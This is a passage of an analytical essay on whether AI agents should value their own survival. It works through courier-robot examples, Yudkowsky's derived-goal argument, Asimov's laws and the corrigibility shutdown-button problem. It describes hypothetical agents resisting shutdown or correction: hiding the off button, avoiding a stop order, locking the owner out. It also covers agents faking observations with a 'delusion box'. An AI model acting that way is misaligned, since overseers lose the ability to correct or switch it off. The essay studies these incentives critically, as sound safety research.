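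*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested the claim about better performance with a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Recognising a digit from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example, and recognising one from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the current digit's effect. It decided by simulating itself with and without the change and comparing how well each version classified recent images. Meanwhile, the experimenters kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a 0 might suddenly count as 9s.

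When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. When labels were swapped every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed poorly and erratically. Man and colleagues got similar results with pictures of clothing. They also alternated periods of stable labels with periods of frequent swaps. The homeostatic network had the best average accuracy, although it was slow to lower its learning rate after raising it during the frequent swaps.

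The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world keeps changing. It didn't test whether vulnerability helps, because Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with one that ran the same simulations but could adjust its rate regardless of the digit it saw. They also didn't compare it with standard methods that adapt the learning process automatically. They describe the network as vulnerable to its own mistakes, but in their published outline of the program, the effect depends on how the network classifies the digit. If it mistakes a 3 for a 7, its learning rate can go up, as it predicted.

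The network's self-preservation also looks derived from its goal of classifying images accurately. It accepts a change to itself only if the change makes it more accurate, so it maintains its learning rate as a means to that goal. A network with built-in self-preservation would keep its learning rate within some range even when this made it less accurate.

Man and colleagues ask what could go wrong with robots "optimized for self-preservation". The 2019 proposal's answer is to give the machines more feelings, so that they can understand the interests of others and have empathy. This would help only if the machines cared about what they understood, since a confidence trickster may understand his victim's feelings very well. The machines could also be at risk. *Artificial consciousness*, a discussion of whether ethical AI needs consciousness, reports a call for a moratorium on research into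 conscious machines until 2050, because they might be able to suffer. Vulnerable robots could suffer too if they really had feelings about damage.

### Survival of the survivors

Designers' intentions may not matter if only self-preserving systems last. Freestone argues in *There is only one goal or drive* that anything which fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, so a system's other pursuits last only if they help it to continue. This reverses the usual account, in which an AI told to manage someone's diary protects itself in order to manage the diary. His example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It lights up only when many others of its kind are nearby, which normally means that it is inside the squid. The light hides the squid from predators, and the squid feeds the bacterium sugar. The bacteria's elaborate signalling exists because it helped them to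 survive and reproduce. He thinks an AI would likewise manage a diary because doing so helped it to continue.

Freestone admits that the central claim is tautological and that even survival "isn't a goal in the true teleological sense". He means that natural selection has no foresight and animals only look designed for a purpose. But if survival isn't strictly a goal, the argument can't show that it is an AI's one real goal.

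A system can also survive without valuing survival. Imagine 100 robot vacuum cleaners in houses with steep stairs. Half have a sensor that turns them back at an edge, which the designers added to keep them on the floor they are cleaning. After a year, nearly all the working cleaners will be ones with the sensor, but none of them values its survival. Schmidgall and Hays (2021) give a more elaborate example in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*. They turned Atari games and simulated robot tasks into worlds where artificial organisms survived and copied themselves. Selection produced complex behaviour, and they stress that it did so without any reward or objective. The organisms persisted because their behaviour happened to keep them alive.

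Freestone also argues that survival must come first because an agent can't achieve anything without surviving, though it can survive without achieving anything else. This makes survival a precondition, which is different from a goal. A chess player needs oxygen to win, but getting oxygen isn't her goal in playing. Some goals don't even require the agent to survive until they are achieved. The robot whose goal is that nothing disturbs the island's birds can achieve it by switching itself off.

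A commenter on the essay points out that many people want sex without children, and that an AI might similarly aim to satisfy its developers rather than to get the upgrades they would provide if satisfied. Freestone answers that humans would start to disappear if enough people avoided having children. That is true, but the size of a population doesn't show what anyone in it wants.

The argument also depends on who or what selects the programs. People decide which ones to keep, and they tend to copy useful programs and delete troublesome ones. A program that lets its owner switch it off could spread to a million computers, while one that resists gets banned. Even if selection did favour systems that value survival, that wouldn't give designers a reason to build them. Freestone himself concludes that we are safe from rogue AI as long as its tasks have no connection with its survival and reproduction,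 which is a reason for designers to keep the two apart.

### Expensive machines and fast reflexes

An owner may want a robot to look after itself simply because losing it would be expensive. Suppose a £20,000 courier robot has delivered its last parcel of the day when a storm arrives with a 10 per cent chance of wrecking it. If its only goal is to deliver parcels, it has no reason to shelter, and its owner's expected loss is £2,000. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher, who works on informatics at the University of Edinburgh, points out that a machine that lets itself be destroyed for little gain wastes money and knowledge. Fisher expects that a machine with no self-preservation would suffer avoidable collisions, overheating and electrical damage, and wouldn't go for repairs. Careless or malicious people could also break it easily.

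This is a strong reason to count the price of the machine, but the price matters to the owner. If replacing the robot would cost L, its designers can add this to the value of its remaining work, V, and the condition for protecting itself becomes:

p(V + L) > c

Now the robot shelters after its last delivery for the same reason it would avoid driving into the owner's car. If the owner decides to scrap it, L falls to zero and the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself. A bonus for survival would remain after that decision, giving the robot a reason to avoid the scrapyard.

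A robot that needs a reflex may not have time to derive it from its other goals. If the robot touches a live wire that will destroy its circuits in a tenth of a second, a planner that takes a second to compare the options is too slow. Even if an instinct is only slightly more efficient than a subgoal, as Yudkowsky thinks, in a case like this a small difference in speed decides whether the robot survives. Still, a reflex doesn't have to be a goal. A fuse protects a circuit quickly without valuing anything, and designers can fit one because they want the machine to do its work. Designers also need a way to override a reflex, since a robot carrying a child out of a fire mustn't drop the child when its hands get hot.

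Fisher distinguishes this sort of protection from a fear of death. For example, his vacuum cleaner goes back to its charger without any sign of panic. Humans evolved a fear of dying because it kept them alive long enough to raise children, but an AI with backups has less need of one. It might instead worry that nobody had backed it up properly, which good engineering can prevent, or that nobody would turn it on again, which is largely a matter of trust. Fisher thinks fear could stop an AI from doing the right thing. He suggests giving it a strong sense that it is temporary, and enough self-preservation to keep it from carelessly destroying itself.

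He then proposes that an AI should weigh three costs:

κ₁ × (harm to people's health) + κ₂ × (harm to their well-being) + κ₃ × (harm to the AI's mind)

The κs are weights, and the AI may do anything that doesn't make things worse overall. Fisher means this as a softer alternative to Asimov's fictional laws, the third of which requires a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying people. Suppose a robot can escape a fire only by pushing past someone, and the bruises count as a weighted harm of 20. If the robot made a backup an hour ago, losing its present mind might count as a harm of 5, so it shouldn't push. If it hasn't made one for a year, the loss might count as 400, so it may push. Regular backups would therefore protect people as well as the robot.

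The formula's third term gives the AI's mind a value of its own, so some self-preservation is built in. The body has no separate term, though presumably it counts as property under people's well-being. Fisher's economic argument supports protecting the body and the knowledge in the mind because both are useful to people. To justify the third term on more than economic grounds, he would need to show that the AI's mind matters in itself. He asks whether switching off human-level AIs would be a kind of genocide, and says he doesn't know.

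### An agent with no other goal

To see where a survival goal leads, it helps to remove all the others. Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent", which resembles AIXI except that the environment can change its program. At each step, its utility is:

u = 1 if its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximises this over a fixed number of future steps. It would do useful work only if that helped keep its program unchanged. It would refuse any upgrade, since even a version that ran twice as fast would score nothing. It can also be too cautious to learn. Suppose pressing a button deletes its program for one step. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it can't find out if the button later becomes harmless.

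Ring and Orseau wanted to show that agents with quite different goals might come to behave like this one, which nobody proposed as a design for a useful machine. They imagined a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter what it observes. A reward-seeking agent with such a box can set its reward to the maximum and leave it there. After that, more work can't raise its reward, and only a change to its program can lower it.

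In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a simpleton's, which always sets the observation to zero. The reward-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact and 0 once the simpleton takes over. These rewards are the same as the survival agent's utility, so if both agents fully understand their environment, they act in the same way, even though the reward-seeking agent's designers gave survival no value.

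Ring and Orseau examined three other kinds of agent:

- A goal-seeking agent can use the box to make it look as though it has achieved its goal. It may first look for somewhere safe to do this, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.
- A prediction-seeking agent can feed itself observations that are easy to predict. But this blinds it to approaching danger, so it has to give up some correct predictions to stay safe.
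- A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it made up, so it has no lasting use for the box. It protects its program in order to go on learning, but being intact isn't enough to give it a high score.

One reason to make survival an explicit goal is that agents may end up like this anyway, but Ring and Orseau's results are too limited to establish that they will. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and the exact match holds only in the special case. It also depends on the agent valuing the reward signal itself rather than what the signal is supposed to measure.

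Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs and proposes avoiding the problem by having the agent learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from that model. He compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen when he can't see or hear them. He cares about the dogs, so he has no reason to fool himself with a picture of happy ones. A courier robot with a delusion box could make itself see an empty van, but its model would still contain the undelivered parcels.

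Hibbard demonstrates this with two examples rather than a general proof. The approach requires designers to describe a parcel well enough for the robot to find parcels in a model it will learn only later. If they succeed, the robot protects its program only as a means to delivering parcels.

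## The argument that no separate survival goal is needed

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommends that an AI value its own survival only as a means to its single top-level goal, "Friendliness", which roughly means helping people and not harming them. Such an AI improves its program, gathers knowledge or protects its hardware only as far as it expects these things to lead to Friendliness. Its interest in surviving comes entirely from Friendliness, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule it.

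### How a means gains and loses value

Yudkowsky calls this design a causal goal system, because value passes backwards from outcomes to the events the AI predicts will lead to them. In his example, taking a certain action is worth 23.75 points and not taking it is worth 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to the action is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29 points. If the AI later puts a lower value on what the action achieves, so that the difference falls to 10.06, the event's value automatically falls to 8.35.

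A means also loses value when the AI stops believing it works. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor, which values a loud noise at 100 points. During a thunderstorm, it notices that noises follow flashes of light. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that flashes cause noises, and if they do, a flash should produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. Flashing its monitor is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points, minus 1 point for the flash itself.

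The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Silence would be surprising if flashes caused noises, so the AI lowers the probability of that to about 17 per cent, and another flash is worth about 16 points. After a second silent flash, the probability drops to 1 per cent. A third flash would be worth 0.95 points, fewer than the AI loses by flashing, so it stops. It still values noise as much as ever, and it gives up without anything like frustration. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a system in which value spreads by association. That system would come to value flashes themselves because they had occurred with thunder, and would keep flashing its monitor even when no noise followed.

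In a causal goal system, an action that leads to a subgoal doesn't always inherit the subgoal's value. Staying intact usually helps a courier robot deliver parcels, and hiding in a cellar forever would keep it intact, but a robot that hides forever delivers nothing. Hiding therefore gets no value from the goal of delivering parcels. A robot that also valued staying intact for its own sake would have some reason to hide.

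Subgoals are a way to save computing time. An AI with enough computing time could judge each action directly by its effect on the top-level goal. In the mailing-list post *ethics is knowable*, Yudkowsky (2001) notes that an ideal goal system can always be viewed as having no subgoals. Its self-preservation would then be only a pattern in its decisions, not the result of a separate survival goal.

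If a robot permanently finishes its only task, everything it could do next has zero value. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that such an AI might do nothing, carry on with a subgoal it had failed to cancel, or act at random. Designers who want the robot to drive back to the depot should therefore assign some value to that too.

### Where self-centred goals come from

Many people find it hard to believe that a mind could care about its own survival only as a means to other goals. Yudkowsky attributes this to natural selection, which acts mainly on individuals and so shaped animals' goals around the individual. In a 1998 message quoted in *Singularity of another kind* (Hughes, 1998), he told anyone who made survival a first priority that "you're just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings."

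An AI designed by engineers has no such history. Yudkowsky argues that its goals will centre on itself only if somebody designs them that way, so designers who leave this out have nothing to suppress. He compares the AI's hardware to his own computer, which many of his plans depend on but which he doesn't value for itself. For example, an AI that manages traffic might need 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion. If a vandal removes one gigabyte, the AI has a reason to recover it, but only because it needs the memory to manage traffic.

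This kind of reasoning can even serve some of the functions of pain. An AI that breaks a toe while crossing a room can work out that putting weight on the toe would worsen the fracture and keep the AI from crossing other rooms. So it walks carefully and gets the toe repaired.

Yudkowsky also considers whether self-concern might come automatically with the ability to represent oneself. If it did, he says, a goal system would value itself, which is only one part of the AI. He says people value their whole selves because the whole organism is what reproduces. This seems right about people, but it shows only that an AI can lack self-centred goals. If developers produce AIs by a process that resembles natural selection, as Hendrycks expects, it could give them such goals.

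Yudkowsky thinks it would be reckless to give an AI selfish instincts on purpose. An AI whose only top-level goal was its own good would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. Other instincts limit human selfishness, and he doubts that even the best evolutionary psychologists could reproduce those limits in a machine.

### Why programmers shouldn't promote a subgoal

Yudkowsky says programmers never have a valid reason to make something a top-level goal of the AI if they want it only as a means. The AI's goals should have the same structure as the programmers' reasons. Suppose they want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping whoever is nearest. They could give self-improvement a higher value than Friendliness, but Yudkowsky tells them to ask why they want the AI to improve itself. Presumably they want this because a more capable AI will help more people later,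 and the AI can hold self-improvement as a subgoal for the same reason.

Making a subgoal a top-level goal separates it from the reasons that limit it. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, programmers give an AI the sole goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone. The programmers wanted the proof so that people could read it, but they left that reason out of the AI's goal. Similarly, a traffic controller that valued fast traffic for its own sake might run over pedestrians to speed it up. A survival bonus has the same fault because it can remain after the owner no longer has a reason to keep the robot.

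An inexperienced AI may not be able to follow the programmers' reasons, but it can take their word that something is useful. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It believes the programmers would tell it so 90 per cent of the time if this were true, but only once in 10,000 times if it were false. When they do tell it so, the probability rises to

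0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9 per cent

Programmers could likewise tell a courier robot that salt water ruins motors. The robot would then keep out of the sea so that it could deliver its parcels, and it could check the claim later when it knew more about motors. The programmers have to be honest about how sure they are. If one in five of the claims they call 99 per cent certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as 80 per cent.

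An AI can also keep taking a precaution that rarely helps, as long as the programmers tell it beforehand that this is to be expected. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that starts out 98 per cent sure that curiosity helps once in every thousand tries would still be 95 per cent sure after 947 failures in a row. A robot that expected its morning brake check to find a fault about once in a thousand days would be just as persistent, so it wouldn't need a survival goal to keep checking.

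### Whether an AI would give itself instincts

People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would turn any useful behaviour into an instinct because instincts are more efficient. He answers with the example of hitting back when someone hits you. People do this by instinct partly because the instinct evolved long before general reasoning, and partly because nerve cells work at only about 200 steps a second, which makes a long chain of thought slow. A computer processor works at billions of steps a second, so once an AI has worked out when hitting back is useful, it can retrace the reasoning almost at once. Yudkowsky guesses that an instinct would be between 0.01 and 1 per cent faster.

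The AI would react slightly faster, but it would sometimes hit back when doing so didn't serve its goals. It would use its present goals to decide whether to make this change, so it would almost certainly keep the reasoning.

The same comparison applies to survival. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 hazards a year and loses a total of 1 point to the time it spends reasoning about them. An instinct would save that point but would send the robot into shelter needlessly 20 times a year, losing 2 points each time. The robot would be 39 points a year worse off with the instinct.

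With different numbers, the instinct would be better than reasoning, as it is for the robot that touches a live wire. Yudkowsky's estimate also covers only reasoning that the AI has already done once, and he accepts that doing it the first time takes far more computing power. But the robot would adopt such a reflex to serve its other goals, and could remove it if it moved to a job without live wires.

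### Three premises and a survival bonus

These points support a general argument against a separate survival goal:

1. Where survival serves the system's other goals, the system will work that out.
2. Giving survival extra value changes what the system does only where survival doesn't serve those goals enough.
3. In those cases, the designers don't want the change.

A separate survival goal would therefore be either useless or unwelcome.

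Freeman made the first of these claims about any AI with long-term goals. Yudkowsky (2000) had already made the more general claim, in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, that past a certain level of intelligence people can specify an AI's ends but not its means. This means that designers don't have to specify survival as a goal, but also that leaving it out won't by itself stop the AI from pursuing it.

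The courier robot in the storm provides a test. Suppose its designers add a bonus of B points for staying intact. It now shelters when

p(V + B) > c

where p is the chance that the storm will wreck it, V is the value of its remaining deliveries and c is what it loses by sheltering. With p = 0.1 and c = 4, a bonus of 50 has these effects:

| Value of deliveries left | Expected loss from carrying on | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
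|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Shelters | Shelters |
| 30 | 3 | Carries on | Shelters |
| 10 | 1 | Carries on | Shelters |

The bonus doesn't change the robot's choice when it has 100 points of deliveries left, but with 30 left, it makes the robot give up 4 points of deliveries to save an expected 3. If 100 robots in that position all sheltered, their owner would lose 400 points. If they all carried on, about ten would be wrecked and the owner would lose about 300.

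In general, the bonus changes the robot's choice only when c lies between pV and p(V + B). The robot then loses an average of c − pV points of deliveries, which is less than pB. In a storm like this one, the average loss is therefore less than 5 points with a bonus of 50 and less than half a point with a bonus of 5. But the smaller bonus changes the choice only when the robot has between 35 and 40 points of deliveries left.

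So the claim about when placing extra value on survival changes behaviour follows from arithmetic, at least for this robot. The argument's assumptions that the system will work out when survival is useful, and that its designers never want it to protect itself more than its other goals require, are easier to doubt.

### When the system reasons badly

Suppose the storm has a 20 per cent chance of wrecking the robot, but the robot estimates 10 per cent. With 30 points of deliveries left, its true expected loss is 6, so it should give up 4 points to shelter. But it calculates a loss of only 3, so it carries on. A bonus of 50 would correct this. With 10 points left, however, the true expected loss is only 2, and the bonus would make the robot shelter when it shouldn't.

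To cancel the error exactly, the bonus would have to equal the value of the remaining deliveries, which is 30 points in one case and 10 in the other. Doubling the robot's estimate of the risk would be simpler and would give the right answer in both cases.

A bonus helps even less if the robot has no self-model. It may estimate the chance of damage as zero, and 0 × (30 + 50) is still zero. It needs better information, or a reward for something it can measure directly, such as the battery level that homeostatic agents regulate.

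For an AI that can't yet predict the results of its actions, Yudkowsky suggests "injunctions", rules to follow even when the AI's own reasoning seems to go against them. His example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early. On most days this wastes half an hour, but being late could mean losing the ticket and a whole day. The traveller also can't foresee everything that might go wrong, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal.

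Yudkowsky would allow no exceptions to some rules, particularly where breaking the rule by mistake would do far more harm than breaking it correctly would do good. Suppose a robot has a rule against driving through deep water. It concludes 100 times that the water is safe, and it is right 90 times. Driving through would gain 1 point each time it was right and lose 30 each time it was wrong, so ignoring the rule would gain 90 points and lose 300. The rule protects the robot without giving survival any value of its own, and the designers can remove it once the robot is waterproof.

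A system can also go on protecting itself after the reason for doing so no longer applies, as a robot running on NARS might. To prevent this, Yudkowsky would have the AI record where its shortcuts came from and, before an important action, check the whole chain of reasons up to the top-level goal. This needn't take much computing power, because the AI can check only the finished plan instead of every plan it considers.

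He worries less about ordinary mistakes, because an AI that sees the bad result will try not to repeat them. But a robot that drives into a river by mistake can't learn from it. Its designers can learn from it and warn their other robots, but that helps a company with a thousand courier robots more than one that has built a single very expensive machine.

### What the stated goals leave out

The designers may also want more protection than the robot's goals call for. Suppose the robot counts only the orders that customers have already placed, which are worth 30 points, while its owner expects another 200 points of orders next month. The expected loss from the storm is 0.1 × 230 = 23 points, but the robot calculates 0.1 × 30 = 3 points and carries on. It would also underestimate the loss if the designers forgot to include the price of the machine.

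A bonus of 200 would make the robot shelter, but counting the orders its owner expects would be better because that number, unlike a fixed bonus, falls when she expects fewer. Yudkowsky would recommend this. When programmers can't get the behaviour they want without promoting a subgoal, he thinks either the AI lacks some part of a working goal system or the programmers haven't fully written down their own motives.

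Writing down every motive may be impossible, though. An owner might want to keep a machine for uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a rough bonus for survival could then be better than an incomplete list. Suppose she knows that the robot's goals leave out something worth between 40 and 60 points. With a bonus of 50, the robot's estimate of its own value is off by at most 10 points, so in a storm with a 10 per cent chance of wrecking it, the mistake loses at most 1 point on average. This is a reasonable way to run a robot in steady use, provided she reviews the figure and can cancel it. But if she will lower the bonus whenever the robot becomes less useful, the bonus is a subgoal that she has written in.

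People may not know which of their goals are means to other goals. Hal, another contributor to the discussion in which Yudkowsky defined his terms, pointed out that we might think we value something for itself when we are really pursuing it to attract a partner. Conversely, a programmer might believe she wants to keep her robot intact so it can make deliveries, when she has actually grown fond of it.

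If she does value the robot's mind for itself, Yudkowsky's rule allows her to give the robot the same goal, because the rule covers only things she wants as a means. This might justify Fisher's formula, which has a separate term for harm to the AI's mind. But she could have the robot value minds of that kind in general. Then, if two such robots were in a burning building, neither would have a reason to save itself before the other.

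### A derived goal can be just as strong

Leaving out the bonus may make very little difference to how hard a robot tries to survive. A robot with 10,000 points of deliveries left and no bonus would give up as much as 1,000 points to avoid a 10 per cent chance of being wrecked or permanently switched off. With a bonus of 50 points, it would give up as much as 1,005. The argument from three premises shows at most that a survival goal is unnecessary, not that a system without one is safe.

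In a mailing-list exchange, Zero Powers objected that distinguishing top-level goals from subgoals doesn't solve the problem of keeping an AI friendly. Yudkowsky replied in *This is how we do it* that the distinction was only meant to clarify the question, and that the solution required a lot more theory.

Yudkowsky relies on the content of the top-level goal for safety. He accepts that many different goals would lead an AI to protect itself, but he thinks such an AI only has reason to want some capable agent to keep pursuing its goals. Another AI with the same goals, newly arrived from a distant star, would do just as well. A Friendly AI should therefore accept being switched off to make way for a better Friendly AI. An AI with a harmful goal would also accept a replacement, but only one that shared that goal.

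The derived design does have one practical advantage. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver whatever parcels its customers want. If they cancel all their orders, it has no deliveries left to protect and so no reason to avoid being switched off. With a survival bonus of 50, it would still give up to 50 points to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown. But the advantage depends on how the designers describe the goal. If the goal is to deliver a particular 1,000 parcels, the robot will still try to deliver them after the customers cancel.

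Yudkowsky also argues that it is better to start with an AI that isn't selfish, because making it selfish later would be much easier than the reverse. He reasons that a Friendly AI would want to correct its designers' mistakes, including the mistake of making it too selfless. The parcel robot has no such goal, and the storm example doesn't support his claim. With 30 points of deliveries left, a robot with the bonus would lose 4 points by its own standards if the designers removed the bonus, while a robot without it would lose 1 point if they added it. With 10 points left, the losses are 2 and 3. So both robots have some reason to resist the change, and which has more depends on the case.

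### Goertzel's Novamente

Not every designer wanted to derive all of an AI's goals from a single goal. Ben Goertzel was developing Novamente, an AI system that stores its knowledge and goals as nodes in a network. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, explains that its goals have no built-in hierarchy and that "MaximizeFriendliness" is one node among others.

He thought Novamente could still come close to Yudkowsky's design if its programmers constantly fed activation to the Friendliness node, so that the system pursued Friendliness eagerly. They would also have to encourage the system to form links that represent its other goals as kinds of Friendliness.

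In Yudkowsky's design, survival can get value only from the top-level goal. In Novamente, whether that was true would depend on the settings and on which links the system had formed. Goertzel doesn't discuss survival here, but a survival node that received activation from a source other than the top-level goal would presumably act like the parcel robot's bonus, even if no designer had chosen to add one.

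Goertzel's main worry applies to both designs. An AI that rewrites itself will almost inevitably make an error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will then use this poorer judgement to guide its next rewrite, and the errors may build up. For example, if the AI lost 1 per cent of its remaining accuracy with each rewrite and nothing corrected the loss, it would have only 37 per cent left after 100 rewrites.

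One might try to prevent this by adding a second goal, that the AI's concept of Friendliness should never change much. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to achieve, because the meaning of each concept in Novamente depends on its links to all the others. The Friendliness node could look the same while everything that gave it meaning had changed. He suggested that regular contact with friendly humans might keep the AI's concept close to theirs, just as contact between people who share a culture keeps their concepts similar, but he didn't think this was certain to work.

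A survival goal in Novamente would have the same weakness, because its effect would depend on what the system counted as itself. Goertzel (2007) later said that Novamente's designers paid unusual attention to how things like the self emerge from lower-level learning. If the system learned its idea of itself this way, that idea could change as it learned more. A goal of keeping itself intact might at first cover one computer and later every machine it was using.

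Yudkowsky objected to treating an AI as a complicated system that drifts. In *supergoal stability*, he wrote that a Friendly AI would be an intelligent being that can make choices. Such an AI would presumably see a change in its idea of Friendliness as an error and try to correct it. This doesn't fully answer Goertzel, since an AI whose judgement has become slightly worse would have to use that same judgement to find the error.

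Yudkowsky later took drift more seriously, at least for AIs whose builders don't understand them well. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expects that by default an AI will improve itself haphazardly, that its values may drift along the way, and that it will eventually become intelligent enough to make its values permanent, whatever they are by then. Such an AI would have reason to protect itself for the sake of its altered values. A survival bonus wouldn't have prevented the drift, and would give the AI one more reason to resist being switched off.

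## Ranking self-preservation against other goals

Designers can combine a survival goal with an agent's other goals using weights, a lexical ranking or a fixed constraint. How strongly the survival goal makes the agent resist shutdown depends on this choice.

With weights, the designers multiply each goal's score by a number and add up the results, as in Freeman's sum for integrity and harm to humans. A large enough gain on one goal can then make up for a loss on another. With a lexical ranking, a lower goal counts only when options tie exactly on every higher goal. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow. With a fixed constraint, the designers set a limit on one goal, and the agent uses its other goals to choose among the options that stay within that limit.

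Suppose a courier robot has four possible routes:

| Route | Value of deliveries | Chance of a wreck | Which robot takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100 | 3% | One that ranks deliveries first |
| Main road | 98 | 2% | One that rules out any risk above 2% |
| Back road | 92 | 0.5% | One that gives survival a weight of 500 points |
| Footpath | 20 | 0.1% | One that ranks survival first |

For the robot with weights, the back road is worth 92 − 0.005 × 500 = 89.5 points, compared with 88 for the main road. The robot with a constraint takes the main road even though the back road is four times safer, because it gains nothing from being safer than the limit. If every route had a risk above 2 per cent, this robot would have no permitted route. Limiting the risk of each trip also doesn't limit the total risk over many trips. A robot that accepts a one in a thousand chance of a wreck on every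 trip has about a 63 per cent chance of being wrecked within 1,000 trips.

### Survival first

Suppose a delivery robot's chance of being wrecked rises by one in a million when it leaves the garage. If survival ranks lexically first, the robot stays in whether the parcels are worth 10 points or 10 billion, because it considers their value only when its options are equally safe. If survival instead has a weight of 500 points, leaving loses the robot an expected 0.0005 points, so it goes out for almost any parcel. With a weight of 10 billion, it still goes out for parcels worth more than 10,000 points, and no finite weight would keep it in for every possible parcel.

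The robot stays in the garage only if that is the safest place. Its owner may well scrap a robot that never delivers anything. If the robot thinks staying in raises its chance of being scrapped by more than one in a million, it will go out, and delivering parcels will become a subgoal of survival. It would then deliver just enough to satisfy the owner, and would prefer any safer way to avoid being scrapped, such as locking her out of the garage.

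A very large weight can cause similar trouble. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and loses 10,000 points if its reward function changes. He warns that in a world like ours, too high a penalty would make an agent put a lot of resources into protecting itself from hazards as unlikely as a giant meteorite. The agent would also be easy to blackmail. If somebody threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars, worth 2 points each, handing them over would make sense if the threat had more than a 0.04 per cent chance of being real. A robot that ranked survival first would hand over everything it had to remove any threat to its existence, however unlikely.

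### Survival last

The best-known ranking that puts survival last is the Three Laws of Robotics, by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless this conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

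If Asimov's laws are ranked lexically, and the robot does as well as it can on each law before considering the next, the Third Law, which requires self-preservation, hardly ever matters. A robot ordered to fetch a parcel as fast as possible would run through a burning yard to save a second. If the first two laws are constraints, the robot only has to carry out the order, and it can follow the Third Law by choosing the safest way. A robot told simply to fetch the parcel would walk around the fire.

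In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), the laws work more like weights. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive the heat. Donovan gives the order casually, so the Second Law carries little weight. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Near the selenium pool is a gas that would damage the robot. As Speedy approaches, the danger grows until the Third Law balances the order, and the robot circles the pool at that distance.

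Suppose the order pulls with a strength of 20, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 60 at the pool, falling by 1 with each metre. The two balance 40 metres away. The engineers try to drive Speedy home by producing more of the gas, but this only moves the balance point. If it adds 10 to the push, Speedy circles at 50 metres instead. Finally, Powell walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law outweighs everything else. The engineers then send the robot to another pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs. An order with a strength of 80 would have outweighed the danger even at the first pool.

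Under a lexical ranking, Speedy would have gone straight to the pool despite the casual order. A robot that maximised expected value would have either fetched the selenium or gone home, because circling 40 metres from the pool gets it neither the selenium nor the safety of the base. Speedy gets stuck because it weighs the order against the danger at each step instead of comparing whole trips. It also doesn't know that the engineers will die without the selenium. If it did, it would have gone into the gas to obey the First Law.

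### The rank of a derived goal

When self-preservation is a subgoal, it takes the rank of the goal it serves, so the Third Law's low rank limits only the self-preservation that comes from that law. Suppose a foreman orders a robot to paint a bridge. If a lorry wrecks the robot before it finishes, it can't carry out the order. The Second Law, which requires obedience, therefore gives the robot a reason to get out of the lorry's way, and it would still have that reason if its makers deleted the Third Law.

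The First Law can give survival an even higher rank, because a robot must be working to prevent a future injury. Under a strict ranking, even a one in a million chance of preventing an injury outweighs any order, including an order to shut down. Survival would therefore take priority in many of the robot's decisions, even though it is last on its list of goals. The robot would still sacrifice itself to save a person, but it might refuse to let anyone switch it off for the night.

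The Second Law doesn't cover conflicting orders. If the foreman tells the robot to stop for good before it has finished the bridge, the designers could have it follow the most recent order. But until he speaks, its only order is to paint the bridge, and it can do that best by making sure it doesn't hear an order to stop. It might start at the far end, where it can't hear him. Ranking an explicit survival goal lower wouldn't prevent this, so the designers have to address the goal that makes survival useful.

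### Paying the agent for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They considered an agent with a shutdown button and set out five requirements for its utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
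4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest attempt scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the button and gives it a separate score, s, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a courier robot has 100 points of deliveries left and there is a 20 per cent chance of a press. It can carry on normally. For 4 points, it can instead hide the button so that nobody can press it, or behave so alarmingly that the chance of a press rises to 60 per cent:

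carry on: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × s

hide the button: 96

cause alarm: 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × s

The robot hides the button if s is below 80, causes alarm if s is above 104, and leaves the button alone in between. If hiding the button or causing alarm meant giving up only 1 point, the safe range would shrink to between 95 and 101. Only s = 100, the value of carrying on, is safe however few points the robot has to give up. Soares and colleagues proved in general that too low a score gives the agent a reason to prevent a press and too high a score gives it a reason to cause one.

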